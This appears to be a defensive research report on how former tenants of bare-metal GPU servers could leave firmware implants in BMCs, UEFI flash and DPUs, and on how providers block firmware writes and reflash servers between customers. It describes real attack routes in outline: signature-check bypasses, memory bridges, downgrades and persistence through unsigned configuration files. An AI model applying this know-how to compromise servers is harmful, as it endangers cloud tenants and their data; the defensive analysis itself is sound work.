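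A former tenant who leaves no code behind may still have the password to the server's BMC. Moore's team showed on real hardware that software with full rights on the host can read the factory password of iLO 4, an older HPE BMC. HPE gives each server a different password and prints it on a label. If the provider never changed it, a former tenant with access to the management network could log in during somebody else's rental.

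Some owners leave the factory password in place. Among controllers that disclosed an administrator password hash, the team found it still in use on 669 of 7,816 iLO 4 controllers, one of 4,185 iLO 5 controllers and none of 2,342 iLO 6 controllers. The counts for the newer models may be too low, because the team had fully searched only the eight-digit passwords and not the longer list of possible passwords that mix letters and digits.

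### From the BMC into the host

The BMC can reach the host mostly through its normal work of managing the console, power and boot media. Moore's team catalogued 1,294 distinct commands through which BMCs from 19 vendors affect the host. Some commands are counted more than once, so the catalogue has 1,498 entries. Of these, 252 are for commands that reach the processors, host memory or UEFI flash at a low level, and another 405 concern UEFI settings and boot control.

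Some of this access involves running code on the host. For maintenance, Dell's BMCs present virtual disks to the UEFI firmware as the server starts, and the host runs software from them before it loads the operating system. An attacker who controlled the BMC could put their own code on these disks, and it would run before even a newly installed operating system started.

Direct memory access does not depend on host software. HPE's iLO 4 has a 16 MB window through which the BMC can read and write the host's memory without being detected by the operating system. In 2019 researchers used this access to recover the encryption keys of the NotPetya malware from a locked host. Others showed similar access from Dell's iDRAC in the same year. A 16 MB window can easily contain credentials or part of the operating system worth altering.

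How difficult this is depends on the server model. On the Supermicro servers that Moore examined, an attacker must run code on the BMC, remove protections, and then wait for the host to restart. Newer boards with ASPEED's AST2600 chip make it even harder. A finding about iLO 4 therefore can't be assumed to apply to a current GPU server without testing that server.

An IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of host memory each device can access, can block this route if the host's configuration turns it on and denies the BMC access to sensitive memory. According to Moore, some hypervisors still map virtual machines' memory so that the BMC can reach it. A tenant who installs a hypervisor on a bare-metal server should therefore check the hypervisor's settings.

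An IOMMU would not stop a compromised BMC from using the console, changing the boot device or altering UEFI settings. It also gives less protection against a compromised GPU or network card, because those devices must read and write some of the tenant's data to work. The host's firmware and operating system configure the IOMMU, so an implant that runs before them may be able to weaken it. An IOMMU is still worth turning on, but it doesn't remove the need to know what firmware the server runs.

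### What NVIDIA and runZero tested

NVIDIA's offensive security team found the 18 vulnerabilities in AMI's BMC firmware, in research that Moore dates to 2023. Without source code, the team worked from a firmware image taken from a device. The flaws ranged from poor password handling to memory errors, and the team used the nine exploits to test what the flaws allowed in practice.

NVIDIA says running code on the BMC before login was not difficult, because the firmware lacked defences that ordinary operating systems have had for years, such as placing programs at unpredictable memory addresses. Several other attacks required a BMC login, which is an obstacle for an outsider but less of one for a tenant who can create an account through the host channel.

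The most important result for a later tenant is that the BMC could read and write the host's UEFI flash directly. After gaining full control of the BMC, the team found a function that allowed this, and confirmed in testing that it could be used to change stored variables and turn off Secure Boot. The team also said an attacker could turn off Secure Boot through the UEFI menus, but a UEFI password would prevent this.

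The flash write shows that an attacker can use the BMC to make a lasting change to another component. If a provider then reflashed only the BMC, the attacker's change to the host's Secure Boot setting would remain. NVIDIA did not report putting the server through reclamation, so the test does not show that the change would survive into the next tenancy. AMI has since patched the flaws, though each server manufacturer had to pass the fixes on to its own customers.

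Moore's company, runZero, did a much broader study in 2026. Its researchers collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and could fully unpack 168 of them. They used language models to help search the code for flaws, then tried to disprove each result before counting it. They ran some of the firmware in emulators and tested nine physical servers, covering five models from two vendors. The work used 38 billion tokens in a month, which is expensive for a hobbyist but affordable for a serious criminal group or an intelligence service.

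After considerable checking, including 396 experiments that failed, the researchers confirmed 123 findings. They rated nine of them critical and 14 high. Exploiting most of the findings requires a valid login, but four sequences of flaws, in firmware from three vendors, gave administrator access without one.

runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists products from Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI, Raritan, H3C and Fujitsu as affected, along with OpenBMC. The company is withholding technical details until vendors have had time to respond. On 15 September 2026 Moore's colleagues disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI software that let an attacker bypass login and gain higher privileges. The OpenBMC flaws deserve particular attention from AI labs because NVIDIA is among the manufacturers that build on it.

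The study divides an attack into five steps: opening a session without a password, gaining administrator rights, gaining full control of the BMC's operating system, changing its firmware, and reaching the host. The evidence is weaker for the later steps. Combining flaws often led to administrator rights or full control of the BMC, and the team confirmed code execution on physical devices. Moore describes changing the firmware as tough and reaching the host as harder still.

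An attacker may not need to modify the firmware. The team found that some BMCs restore unsigned configuration files, which lets added code run at every start, and demonstrated this on about four generations of hardware. The study identifies many more ways into a BMC and provides some evidence of persistence, but it did not involve rentals or reclamation, or show that anything reached a second tenant.

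The exposure figures cover only the first step. Before the study, 2.0% of the out-of-band devices runZero found on the public internet were open to an attacker with no password. The new flaws raised that to 22.9%. In a sample of devices on companies' internal networks, the share rose from 8.3% to 29.2%.

The public figure is probably too low because its total includes decoys that security researchers had set up, which were more than a fifth of the machines that answered on the internet. Without them, the public share would be about 29%, close to the internal one. The internal sample comes from company inventories and does not show how GPU clouds compare. But it suggests that a provider relying on BMC passwords alone is taking a substantial risk, since more than a quarter of the devices in that sample could be accessed without one.

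Attackers have already used BMC flaws. On 25 June 2025, CVE-2024-54085 became the first BMC flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. It lets an attacker bypass login in the Redfish service of AMI's MegaRAC firmware. Moore also points to JungleSec, ransomware that attackers deployed through BMCs in 2018. Both cases are evidence that attackers have accessed BMCs, not that their code persisted between tenants.

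### The network-boot flaw of October 2026

On 22 October 2026 TianoCore, an open-source firmware project, disclosed a critical flaw in EDK II, the code that most hardware makers use to build their UEFI firmware. The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, is in the part that starts a machine over the network. *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that TianoCore rated it 9.5 out of 10. An attacker who can reach the server over the network during startup can run code on it without a password before the operating system loads.

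Bare-metal providers have more reason than most companies to care about this attack, because many install each tenant's operating system over the network. The attack can reliably crash a server, but to run code, the attacker must also know which firmware build the server has. Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, adds that the attacker has only a few moments during each start and must tune the attack to the hardware.

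Google and Anthropic, whose AI models independently found the EDK II PXE flaw, trace the error to April 2008, so a server with much older firmware than the version in TianoCore's advisory could have it too. EconoTimes' *EDK II PXE Vulnerability Carries Critical 9.5 CVSS 4.0 Score* (2026) describes the affected systems too narrowly, as those running a specific development build, because the advisory identifies the main version of the code as of 14 September 2026.

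In a laboratory, Google's researchers ran code that altered the firmware's signature checks while a server was starting. The server then loaded an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot was still on. A tenant who checked only the Secure Boot setting would have seen nothing unusual.

The published accounts of this test do not describe a write to flash, so they do not establish whether the flaw permits persistence. If the altered checks existed only in memory, as the description suggests, a restart would restore the originals from flash. Whether an attacker could also alter the flash probably depends on the server model, since manufacturers lock it at different points during startup. UEFI variables may be an easier target, because software running at that stage can normally change ordinary boot settings. The Aptio flaw differs in that it also lets an attacker bypass the flash's write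 protection.

A former tenant would also have trouble using the network-boot flaw after leaving, because they would need another machine on the server's boot network when the server restarts. A provider that isolates that network would prevent this. If the isolation failed, the flaw would give them another way to hijack provisioning, a problem Demirkapi also raised.

The source code has already been fixed, but each manufacturer has to include the fix in its firmware for each server model. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines. Until a manufacturer releases corrected firmware, a provider that reflashes a server with the latest approved UEFI firmware will remove an implant from that chip but reinstall the vulnerability.

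## Keeping tenants from writing firmware during the rental

If tenants cannot write to a server's firmware, the provider has much less to clean up after the rental. The tenant controls the host completely and can remove any block in its operating system, so the protection has to sit in the BMC, the flash, the cards or separate hardware.

The *Security Overview* in the manuals for OpenStack, an open-source cloud system, recommends preventing the host from accessing the BMC or changing boot settings. Closing one route to the firmware leaves the others open, so a careful provider needs several more controls.

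### Closing the routes into the BMC

The simplest control is to give tenants no BMC account, not even a limited one. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-3821* (2026) describes a flaw in two Supermicro boards that could let someone with a low-privilege BMC login run code on the controller. An administrator account is riskier. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* credits the red team at CoreWeave, a GPU cloud, with finding a flaw that could let a BMC administrator run commands on the controller's underlying system.

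The provider next has to close or filter the host channel, which for IPMI commands is usually the Keyboard Controller Style (KCS) interface. Lenovo's *IPMI over Keyboard Controller Style (KCS) Access* strongly advises turning KCS off unless software on the server needs it. Lenovo's maintenance tools do need it, so an administrator has to turn it on before using them and off afterwards. If the administrator forgets to turn it off, the next tenant could get a server with the channel open.

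Ideally, the host cannot reverse the setting. Some Intel servers let an administrator choose among three KCS policies, which range from allowing all commands to denying them all. Intel's *Changing the KCS Policy Control back to Allow all* says only an authenticated out-of-band session can undo the "Deny All" policy. A tenant with full rights on the host but no BMC password could not reopen the channel.

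Moore reports that bare-metal providers disable KCS. He ranks this second among the controls he recommends to server operators, after turning off IPMI on the network. He also suggests blocking the host drivers that use these channels. Blocking the drivers helps a company running its own servers, but a bare-metal tenant can load them again.

Providers can manage servers without IPMI. NVIDIA says its Infra Controller uses only Redfish to control power, set the boot order and update firmware. But the host may be able to reach Redfish too. Moore describes a network link inside the server that connects the host to the BMC without going through a switch, and Lenovo's tools use a special Redfish account to configure the BMC from the host. Lenovo provides a separate setting to restrict that account, so a provider has to check that setting as well as KCS.

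Disabling unneeded memory bridges is a separate step. Moore named only ASPEED's AST2400 and AST2500 chips in the slides for his first talk, but in the slides for a second talk he says the newer AST2600 also ships with the bridges enabled. He also warns that the BMC's security bits can be cleared later. A provider therefore should not assume that a newer chip is safe, and after each BMC update should test from the host that the bridges are closed.

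### How a signed update works

A tenant may still find a way to send firmware to a component. Signature verification is meant to ensure that the component installs only images its manufacturer has approved:

1. The manufacturer finishes the image, including its version number, and computes a hash, a short value that changes if anything in the image changes.
2. It uses a private key to create a signature from the hash, then distributes the image and signature together.
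3. The server component loads the image into working memory or a spare area of flash and computes the hash again.
4. It uses the manufacturer's public key to check that the signature matches this hash. The public key need not be secret, but the component must store it where an attacker cannot replace it.
5. It checks that the image's version is not older than the oldest version allowed.
6. If both checks succeed, it writes the image to the flash it starts from, or switches to the spare area.

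The component accepts an image *m* with signature *s* only if Verify(*public key*, H(*m*), *s*) succeeds and version(*m*) ≥ *v*, where H is the hash function and *v* is the minimum version.

A checksum such as CRC32 is also a short value calculated from the image, but calculating it requires no secret key. Checksums are good at detecting damage from a faulty cable or an interrupted download. They cannot prove who wrote the image, because anyone who changes the firmware can calculate a matching checksum.

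Eclypsium's *Insecure Firmware Updates in Server Management Systems* quotes NIST's requirement that authenticated updates be the "exclusive" way to change firmware, except for a secure local update by someone physically present. A memory bridge that reaches the flash controller violates this requirement even if the signature check has no flaws.

**Blocking downgrades.** An old image keeps its valid signature after researchers find a flaw in it, so without the version check an attacker could reinstall the flawed image. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026) describes a case where rolling back firmware could restore a flaw in AMD's security processor that AMD had patched in 2024. That attack needs physical access, so an ordinary tenant could not carry it out, but Moore lists forced downgrades among the techniques for running code on BMCs. Blocking downgrades may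 also prevent the provider from returning to an earlier version if an update causes faults.

**Write-protecting the flash.** Write protection is meant to stop the host from bypassing the signature check by writing directly to the chip. On an ordinary board, a firmware flaw such as the one in Aptio can remove this protection, and a compromised BMC may be able to get around it. A lock that depends on neither the UEFI firmware nor the BMC is stronger, but it requires extra hardware.

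### Restricting the host's control of DPUs

NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs trust the host by default, so NVIDIA's *DPU Mode Installation* tells operators to disable RShim (a direct connection from the host to the card) during setup. The default settings also let the host update a BlueField-3's firmware, write to its flash and change its global settings, according to NVIDIA's *NIC Subsystem Management*.

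By default, the host can switch the card from DPU mode to NIC mode. In NIC mode, a BlueField-3's own processors are inactive and the card works as an ordinary network adapter. On a rented server, this could let a tenant turn off the software that the provider uses to control the tenant's network.

NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes a Zero Trust mode, also called Restricted mode, which the host cannot turn on or off. The provider controls it from the DPU's operating system or BMC, and can use it to disable RShim and block firmware writes from the host. When the mode is on, the host's configuration tool marks the DPU's operating mode as read-only, so a tenant can check for it.

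A provider could still misconfigure this mode. The change takes effect only after a power cycle, and individual permissions override the general mode. NVIDIA's software refuses to switch a card to Restricted while certain permissions, including firmware updates and flash access, are explicitly enabled. Even so, a provider should read back the individual permissions, because a card in Restricted mode might still allow firmware writes.

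NVIDIA does not support Zero Trust in NIC mode, the default for its BlueField SuperNICs. A provider that uses these cards as plain network adapters needs another way to protect the cards' firmware, and a lab should ask the provider what it uses.

### How signature checks have failed

Eclypsium knew about the weakness it used in Cloudborne from its research on the X8 through X11 generations of Supermicro servers. None of these servers verified a signature on BMC firmware. On the X9 and X10 servers, software on the host could send an update over KCS without logging in, and the researchers installed modified firmware with Supermicro's official tools.

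The X10's firmware had a CRC32 checksum for each region, which the researchers recalculated. On the X11, Supermicro had encrypted small parts of the image. This made the firmware harder to read but did not prove who had written it, because the firmware contained the keys, and the same keys could encrypt a modified image. Eclypsium found the keys and built a working image in less than two hours, before it had installed a processor in the motherboard.

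Supermicro then added signature checks, but the BMC relied on a table in the update file to determine which regions the signature covered, and it did not properly confirm that the table was genuine. The security firm Binarly could therefore make the BMC verify Supermicro's original code while installing changed code from the same file.

Supermicro needed three rounds of fixes. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) explains that Binarly bypassed the fix for a flaw disclosed in January 2025 and found a similar flaw in other products. The bypass and the similar flaw were disclosed in September 2025 as CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198. Binarly then bypassed the fixes for both, one of which had removed checks that Supermicro added in the first round.

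The bypass of CVE-2025-7937's fix let Binarly replace the BMC's bootloader, so Binarly's own code ran at one of the earliest stages each time the BMC started. On the board with CVE-2025-6198, modified code ran whether or not the BMC's root-of-trust feature was on. A provider's statement that it has enabled a root of trust is therefore incomplete without the board model and firmware version.

Ivanov reviewed the January 2026 patches and concluded that they fix the validation flaws. They also block downgrades to the earlier versions he examined. The BMC had previously accepted a much older, vulnerable image, according to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026).

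Ivanov still had two reservations. Supermicro had not replaced its signing key, so the signatures on old images remain valid and only the other checks block them. On the board with CVE-2025-6198, the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, while the older check ran in a more protected environment. An attacker who already had full control of the BMC could potentially bypass the new check.

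Moore's 2026 study for runZero found that the problem extends beyond Supermicro. In one vendor's firmware image, the researchers found only a CRC32 checksum. Another vendor's BMC read the public key from a file that a user could replace, so an attacker could supply both the key and a matching signature. A third had a memory error that a malicious file could trigger during verification. Moore's slides identify these vendors only by letter, so a lab cannot tell from them whether its server is affected.

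Even a perfect signature check on firmware updates would not stop an attack through the unsigned configuration files that Moore's team found. Moore says a reset does not clear code added this way. He rates the flaw, CVE-2026-65221, as medium severity, which seems low for a server that passes between customers.

| Weakness | Access required | Patch status |
|---|---|---|
| No signature check on Supermicro X8 to X11 | Administrator on the host, or a BMC administrator's password | Supermicro promised signed updates on new products; X10 and X11 owners had to request them |
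| CVE-2025-7937, on the X12STW-F board | BMC administrator | First fix failed; version 01.08.08 works |
| CVE-2025-6198, on the X13SEM-F board | BMC administrator | First fix failed; version 01.06.10 works |
| CVE-2026-65221, unsigned configuration files | BMC administrator | No fixed version in runZero's notice |

The need for BMC administrator access is an obstacle only if the provider has closed the host channels. Otherwise a tenant may be able to create an administrator account from the host and log in over the internal network link.

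In its general advice on its 2026 findings, runZero tells owners to watch each manufacturer's advisories and isolate their BMCs in the meantime. Until a manufacturer releases a patch, isolation may be a provider's only protection.

### AWS Nitro's separate controller

On an ordinary server board, the BMC often checks its own updates and starts from its own flash, so a flaw in the BMC can defeat this protection. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has moved this control to separate hardware called the Nitro System.

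AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes the server as having two parts. The tenant's software runs on the main board. A card called the Nitro Controller, with its own processor and firmware, manages the server and is its root of trust. The Nitro Security Chip sits on the main board and enforces the controller's commands there.

While the server is running, the Security Chip intercepts every operation on the board's non-volatile storage and slower management buses. AWS says the chip prevents the main processors from updating firmware in bare-metal mode. The chip also sits on the high-speed connection between the host and the BMC, so AWS can block traffic between them. If the chip works as described, this protection holds even when the BMC's software has left a memory bridge open.

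At startup, the chip also holds the main processors and the BMC in reset while the Nitro Controller checks its own firmware and then the rest of the system's firmware, including the UEFI and BMC firmware. If the controller finds a change in its own firmware, AWS removes the server from service.

On a bare-metal server, which has no hypervisor, the Nitro Controller manages the main board through a private connection to the BMC and through the Security Chip, according to AWS's *Passive communications design*. The controller accepts only authenticated commands from AWS's management systems and never starts a connection to them. AWS would treat an attempt to do so as a sign of a fault or an intrusion. AWS has also proved mathematically that the controller's code for reading commands from the network is free of memory errors, which researchers keep finding in BMCs.

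AWS's Nitro design is much stronger than a BMC with KCS turned off, because a single mistake in the BMC's firmware should not let the tenant write to flash. The Nitro Controller can still approve updates, so AWS's guide for SAP customers is too broad when it says the hardware blocks "all write access to non-volatile storage".

All of this evidence comes from AWS, and a tenant cannot inspect the Security Chip. The documentation is specific about the main board and the Nitro Cards but does not explain how AWS protects the firmware inside a GPU, which the tenant's software communicates with directly. A lab renting GPUs from AWS should ask about GPU firmware separately.

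NVIDIA's design for GPU clouds also puts control in separate hardware, the DPU, but for a narrower purpose. NVIDIA describes the DPU as standing between the host and the data centre's network. The description doesn't place it between the host's processors and the UEFI flash, so a provider that uses it still has to secure the BMC and the server board.

### What tenants give up

**BIOS settings.** DigitalOcean tenants have to file a ticket for each BIOS change and wait for staff to review and schedule it. Enabling Intel TDX, a security feature that protects virtual machines from the software that hosts them, may require DigitalOcean to reprovision the server. This is a minor inconvenience for a training cluster that keeps the same settings for months, but it would be a much bigger one for a team that tunes hardware every week.

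Oracle considered preventing customers from changing firmware but decided against it. In a blog post co-written by David Carne, Oracle says customers wanted to configure network cards and drives, and to run firmware versions they had approved for critical workloads. Instead, Oracle uses separate hardware to restore the firmware between customers. It also locks the server electrically before handing it over, but the post does not list the components the lock covers.

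Oracle's choice gives tenants more freedom but leaves a risk during the rental. If an intruder breaks into a lab's host and alters its firmware, the change could survive a reinstall of the operating system, because Oracle restores the firmware only between customers. Blocking firmware writes would protect the lab from its own intruders as well as from former tenants. For a company whose model weights are its most valuable asset, that protection is probably worth the loss of flexibility.

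A tenant without access to the BMC depends on the provider's service to restart a crashed server. Providers can still give such tenants a console, as AWS does with its interactive serial console for diagnosing startup and network problems.

NVIDIA's Zero Trust mode can deny the host access to a network card's hardware counters, which engineers may need to diagnose a slow training job. On an InfiniBand network, some management tools also run only on the DPU, which the tenant can't access. The provider can set these restrictions individually, so it can block firmware writes but leave the counters readable. A lab should ask for this before signing, because every change needs a power cycle.

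Eclypsium points out that Supermicro's tools let an administrator copy the BMC's current firmware and compare it with a known image. A tenant who cannot reach the BMC loses that independent check and has to rely on the provider or on signed measurements. But a copy supplied by the BMC is weak evidence if the BMC is compromised. Moore notes that iLOBleed faked a firmware upgrade and stayed in place, and a similar implant might return a clean image when an administrator asked for a copy.

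## Cleaning and reflashing a returned server

Restrictions on firmware writes can fail, and Oracle lets tenants change firmware. In either case, the provider has to return the server to a known state before renting it out again. This is harder than erasing a disk because a component's current firmware often installs its own replacement. If that firmware contains an implant, the provider is relying on compromised code to install the clean version.

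### The order of work

A thorough reclamation has ten steps. The published procedures of Oracle, NVIDIA and OpenStack each leave some of them out.

1. Isolate the server from the former tenant's networks and from other servers.
2. Preserve any evidence the provider may need, such as BMC logs and a copy of the old firmware.
3. Remove all power, including the auxiliary power that keeps the BMC running.
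4. Start from a trusted controller that the tenant could not reach.
5. Write a known image to every component that supports it, beginning with the BMC.
6. Clear settings and user accounts, including UEFI variables.
7. Replace the BMC's passwords and any keys or certificates stored on the server.
8. Erase the logs and the drives.
9. Restart the server so that every component loads its new firmware.
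10. Verify the result before returning the server to the pool.

Unless the provider isolates a returned server from the network, the former tenant might send commands to an implant during cleaning. On its InfiniBand clusters, Oracle removes the server's network adapters from the customer's partition, which is InfiniBand's version of a private network. The partition lists adapters by a hardware identifier, but a tenant with full rights on the host can change that identifier. Oracle therefore records at the factory which identifier belongs at each switch port, and the network shuts off any port where the identifier doesn't match. A provider without such a record might remove the wrong identifier and leave the server connected.

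Removing power erases any code held only in the BMC's memory, so an investigator who wants that code has to copy it while the power is on. The flash is better read directly from the chip after the BMC has stopped. Doing both for every server would be slow, so a reasonable compromise is to save the logs every time and copy the flash only from a random sample and from servers that show anything unusual.

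Carne, in *First principles baking security into the cloud*, says Oracle designs its servers so that it can cut power to components regardless of what software they are running. Oracle power-cycles each server before assigning it, which clears any malicious code in memory. The provider should power-cycle the server before writing firmware, because an interruption halfway through an update can leave a component unable to start. OpenStack's *Node cleaning* says this is why its bare-metal service, Ironic, blocks operators from changing a server's power state during cleaning.

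The BMC is reflashed before the UEFI firmware because a compromised BMC may be able to rewrite the UEFI flash, as NVIDIA's offensive security team showed. The UEFI firmware is reflashed before the cards because many of the tools that update cards run on the host.

The provider has to install new BMC firmware before deleting BMC accounts and changing passwords, because a compromised BMC could falsely report that it had deleted an account, or record the new password. The provider must also change the password in its own management software. OpenStack warns that a mismatch during a password change can lock Ironic out of the BMC.

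A drive's firmware carries out the erase command, so altered firmware could report an erasure that never happened. It is safer to rewrite the firmware before erasing the drive. Ironic makes a sensible exception for the drives' metadata, which it destroys early so that the server cannot restart into the former tenant's system. It erases the rest later.

### Three ways to write firmware

The method of writing determines how much of the returned server the provider has to trust.

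| Method | What carries out the write | What the provider must trust | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the running component | The component's current firmware | That firmware, its signature check and its report of success | An implant can block or fake the update |
| Through a separate root of trust | Dedicated hardware that the tenant cannot reach | That hardware's firmware, the images it receives and its wiring | It directly reaches only the chips that the board's designer connected to it |
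| Directly to the flash chip | A programming device connected to the chip | The device, the image and the technician | It is slow, and some components have no accessible chip |

Reflashing through the running component is usually the cheapest method because it uses the manufacturer's ordinary update process and needs no extra hardware. But the component's signature check may be faulty, as in the Supermicro flaws covered by heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards*. If a former tenant had exploited such a flaw, the provider would be relying on firmware written by that tenant to install the clean image.

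*Clearance Of Bare Metal Resource To Trusted State Usable In Cloud Computing* (Tuttle, Cela and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft patent application, describes a server board with a separate root of trust that the tenant cannot access. This trusted part has its own processor and a store of known images. When a tenant releases the server, a controller in the rack signals the board to start from the trusted part, which wipes the storage the tenant could use and installs a known UEFI image.

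In some versions of the design, the rack controller also runs a timer to detect a stalled process, and lets the server start normally only after checking that cleaning succeeded. Otherwise, a process that stopped halfway could leave a half-cleaned server in the pool. Microsoft filed the first version of its patent application in February 2018, a year before Eclypsium published Cloudborne, so at least one large provider was already working on the problem, although the application does not show that Microsoft built the system.

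A technician can connect a programming device directly to the flash chip and overwrite its contents while the server is off. This process uses no firmware on the server, so an implant cannot interfere. But the technician has to find every relevant chip, and a full overwrite can erase information unique to the board, such as serial numbers and network addresses. The method is therefore better suited to a server suspected of being compromised than to hundreds of routine returns.

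### iLOBleed's false upgrade

The iLOBleed implant shows why a successful update message is weak evidence. It infected iLO 4, the BMC in HPE's Gen8 and Gen9 servers. According to Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant*, the Iranian security firm Amnpardaz found that attackers were using it to wipe servers' disks. The implant stayed in the BMC when the owner reinstalled the operating system, so it could wipe the disks again.

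iLOBleed also blocked BMC updates without producing an error, then reported that the new version was in place. Amnpardaz found a clue on the login page, which displayed version 2.55 but still had the visual design of version 2.30. Another attacker could remove that clue by copying the newer page.

If a provider had reflashed an infected server through iLO, the update would have been recorded as successful even though the implant remained, and a later check of the version number would have seemed to confirm it. IBM promised in 2019 to reflash every returned BMC, but this would have the same weakness if IBM wrote the image through the BMC's running firmware. Cutting power alone would not have removed the implant, because it was stored in flash. Writing to the chip directly or through a separate root of trust would have avoided the problem, since neither method depends on the running BMC.

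HPE's newer iLO 5 has a hardware root of trust, but Eclypsium warns that iLOBleed could still affect servers that accept older, flawed firmware. Eclypsium advises owners to install the latest version and then turn off downgrades.

### Settings that outlast reflashing

Moore's team found an unsigned-configuration flaw, CVE-2026-65221, that could defeat reclamation without any change to the BMC's firmware, because the added code arrives in a restored settings file. Moore says the BMC calculates a checksum for that file but discards the result.

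Reflashing the BMC may not remove a former tenant's code if the provider keeps the existing settings to avoid configuring the network again. Code stored in those settings could still run at the next start, even if the firmware version is correct and the image's hash matches the manufacturer's. Restoring the settings from a backup made before cleaning could also put the code back.

The safer procedure is to erase the settings area along with the firmware, then configure the BMC from the provider's own template. An ordinary reset is not enough for this flaw, but a full erase of the flash should be if the BMC keeps all its settings there. Some BMCs have a second storage chip, and because runZero is still withholding technical details, a provider may have to ask the manufacturer which storage to erase.

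### Oracle's hardware root of trust

Oracle's account of reflashing is unusually detailed for a large provider. Carne sorts a server's memory into three groups. Permanent memory cannot hold an implant because nobody can change it after manufacture, and Oracle's hardware group checks suppliers' claims that a chip is permanent. Working memory empties when the power goes off. Oracle concentrates on the third group, flash and similar chips, because they keep their contents without power and can be rewritten.

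Oracle considered using Secure Boot or similar startup checks to verify the firmware instead of replacing it. Carne says the company decided against this because such checks rely mainly on UEFI code, which is complex and has had many security flaws. Reflashing also lets Oracle install security updates across all its servers.

The process starts with custom hardware that neither the tenant nor a hypervisor can access:

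1. The root of trust verifies a BMC image that it has received from Oracle's control systems. Using electrical signals on the BMC's pins, it erases the BMC's storage and writes the new image.
2. The BMC starts from that image. It then erases the UEFI flash and writes an image supplied by the root of trust.
3. The host starts with the new UEFI firmware, and Oracle erases and rewrites the firmware of components such as network cards, NVMe drives and the GPU.
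4. The root of trust sends electrical signals that lock or disconnect parts of the server before the next tenant receives it.

The BMC's old firmware is not involved in the erasure, so an implant like iLOBleed could not fake it. Oracle used a logic analyser, which records electrical signals, to confirm that the root of trust sent some of the critical commands, including the one that erases the chip.

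If the process fails or reports an error, Oracle keeps the server out of service until its security team finishes investigating. This gives Oracle a chance to find tampering that interferes with the wipe, but an implant that the wipe removes without error might leave no record.

The evidence is weaker for the cards. Oracle uses a mix of root-of-trust routines, UEFI routines and manufacturers' own tools. It can force some components to start from permanent code inside the chip, which bypasses any altered firmware. A manufacturer's tool may send the update through the running firmware, which, if altered, could again falsely report success. Carne does not specify which method is used on which components.

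The order of the steps also leaves a gap, because the cards still have the former tenant's firmware when the host starts in step 3. An altered card might interfere with the host before Oracle cleans the card. Oracle could reduce this risk by disabling the cards' boot code and restricting their access to host memory, but Carne does not mention either measure.

Oracle advertises "clean firmware for every new tenancy", and Oracle's *Secure Compute* says the process applies to every type of instance, so it should cover GPU servers. The published claims leave several things for a lab to ask about:

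| What Oracle claims | What it leaves undisclosed |
|---|---|
| It reflashes the BMC and UEFI firmware | The versions it installs and the hashes a tenant could compare |
| It reflashes the GPU | The GPU models, the writing method, and whether it also covers NVSwitch chips and GPU board controllers |
| It reflashes network cards | The card models and the writing method for each |
| It confirms that the process finished | What it checks, and whether a tenant can see the result for its own server |
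| It withholds servers that fail | How often this happens and what its investigations have found |

Carne's post is also inconsistent about which firmware is reinstalled. Carne writes in one place that the root of trust installs known images of "all firmware", and in another refers to "security-critical" components. A modern GPU server has about two dozen items with firmware, so the difference could matter, and a lab should ask for a list of the ones covered.

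Oracle also says the InfiniBand adapters in its servers with NVIDIA GB200 GPUs accept only signed firmware, even though tenants have full rights on the host. Oracle's general offer of firmware freedom therefore has at least one exception. An attacker would have to get past the signature check to install an implant in those adapters, and only then would the wipe matter.

Carne says the Cloudborne weakness did not affect Oracle. The design makes that believable for the BMC, but Oracle cites no outside test. Oracle executive Nathan Thomas told Computer Weekly that he didn't think any other provider had quite followed the same pattern. AWS has tackled the same problem with its own hardware, although its published design emphasizes blocking writes more than wiping firmware between tenants.

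A smaller GPU cloud would struggle to copy Oracle's approach. Oracle designs its own server boards and develops their BMC and UEFI firmware, so it can connect a separate chip to the BMC's pins. A company that buys finished servers needs the manufacturer to have built in something similar.

### BlueField's stored recovery images

NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU has its own recovery process. NVIDIA's *Bare-metal Reprovisioning* describes two "golden images" stored by the DPU's BMC, one for the DPU's UEFI firmware and one for its network hardware. They let the DPU start and fetch its full operating image over the network.

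Only the server's root of trust can start the recovery. The DPU's BMC rejects the command if it comes from the management network or from the DPU's own operating system. The DPU's connection to the server must be in reset, which should keep the host from interfering, or the process stops with an error. The BMC then writes both golden images, and the DPU boots from the network and installs its operating image. A final reset activates the new network firmware.

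By default, the BMC allows 15 minutes for the golden images and 60 minutes for the network start. The root of trust can also disconnect the DPU and its BMC from the management network, and they stay disconnected through restarts until they are reconnected. This lets a provider keep the card isolated until it is ready for recovery.

The DPU's BMC stores the golden images, but the process does not rewrite that BMC's firmware. An attacker who controlled that BMC could in principle replace the images the provider uses for recovery. The provider should therefore clean the DPU's BMC before starting the process, then reload the golden images from its own copy.

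By default, the BMC skips the write and reports "Component image is identical" if the new image has the same version number as the stored one. Reloading the firmware would therefore leave an altered image in place if it had the expected version number. For the network image, the BMC takes the version from the file's name.

NVIDIA provides an option to force the firmware write, which usually takes one to three minutes, so a provider has little reason not to use it after every rental. The provider can also query the BMC for the SHA-256 hash of each stored image. Comparing hashes is much better than comparing version numbers, although a compromised BMC could return a false hash.

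The recovery process works only when the card is in DPU mode, so a provider that uses BlueField cards as ordinary network adapters needs another method.

### What OpenStack Ironic cleans by default

A provider that doesn't want to write its own reclamation software can use Ironic, which cleans each server automatically before its first tenant and again between tenants. According to OpenStack, the default cleaning erases the local drives but does not reset UEFI settings or reflash firmware.

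Ironic assigns a priority to each cleaning step and skips any step with a priority of zero. According to the current documentation, the steps skipped by default include updating firmware, restoring UEFI settings to their factory values, resetting Secure Boot keys and, on Dell servers, resetting the BMC. A provider has to turn on the steps it wants and supply the firmware images.

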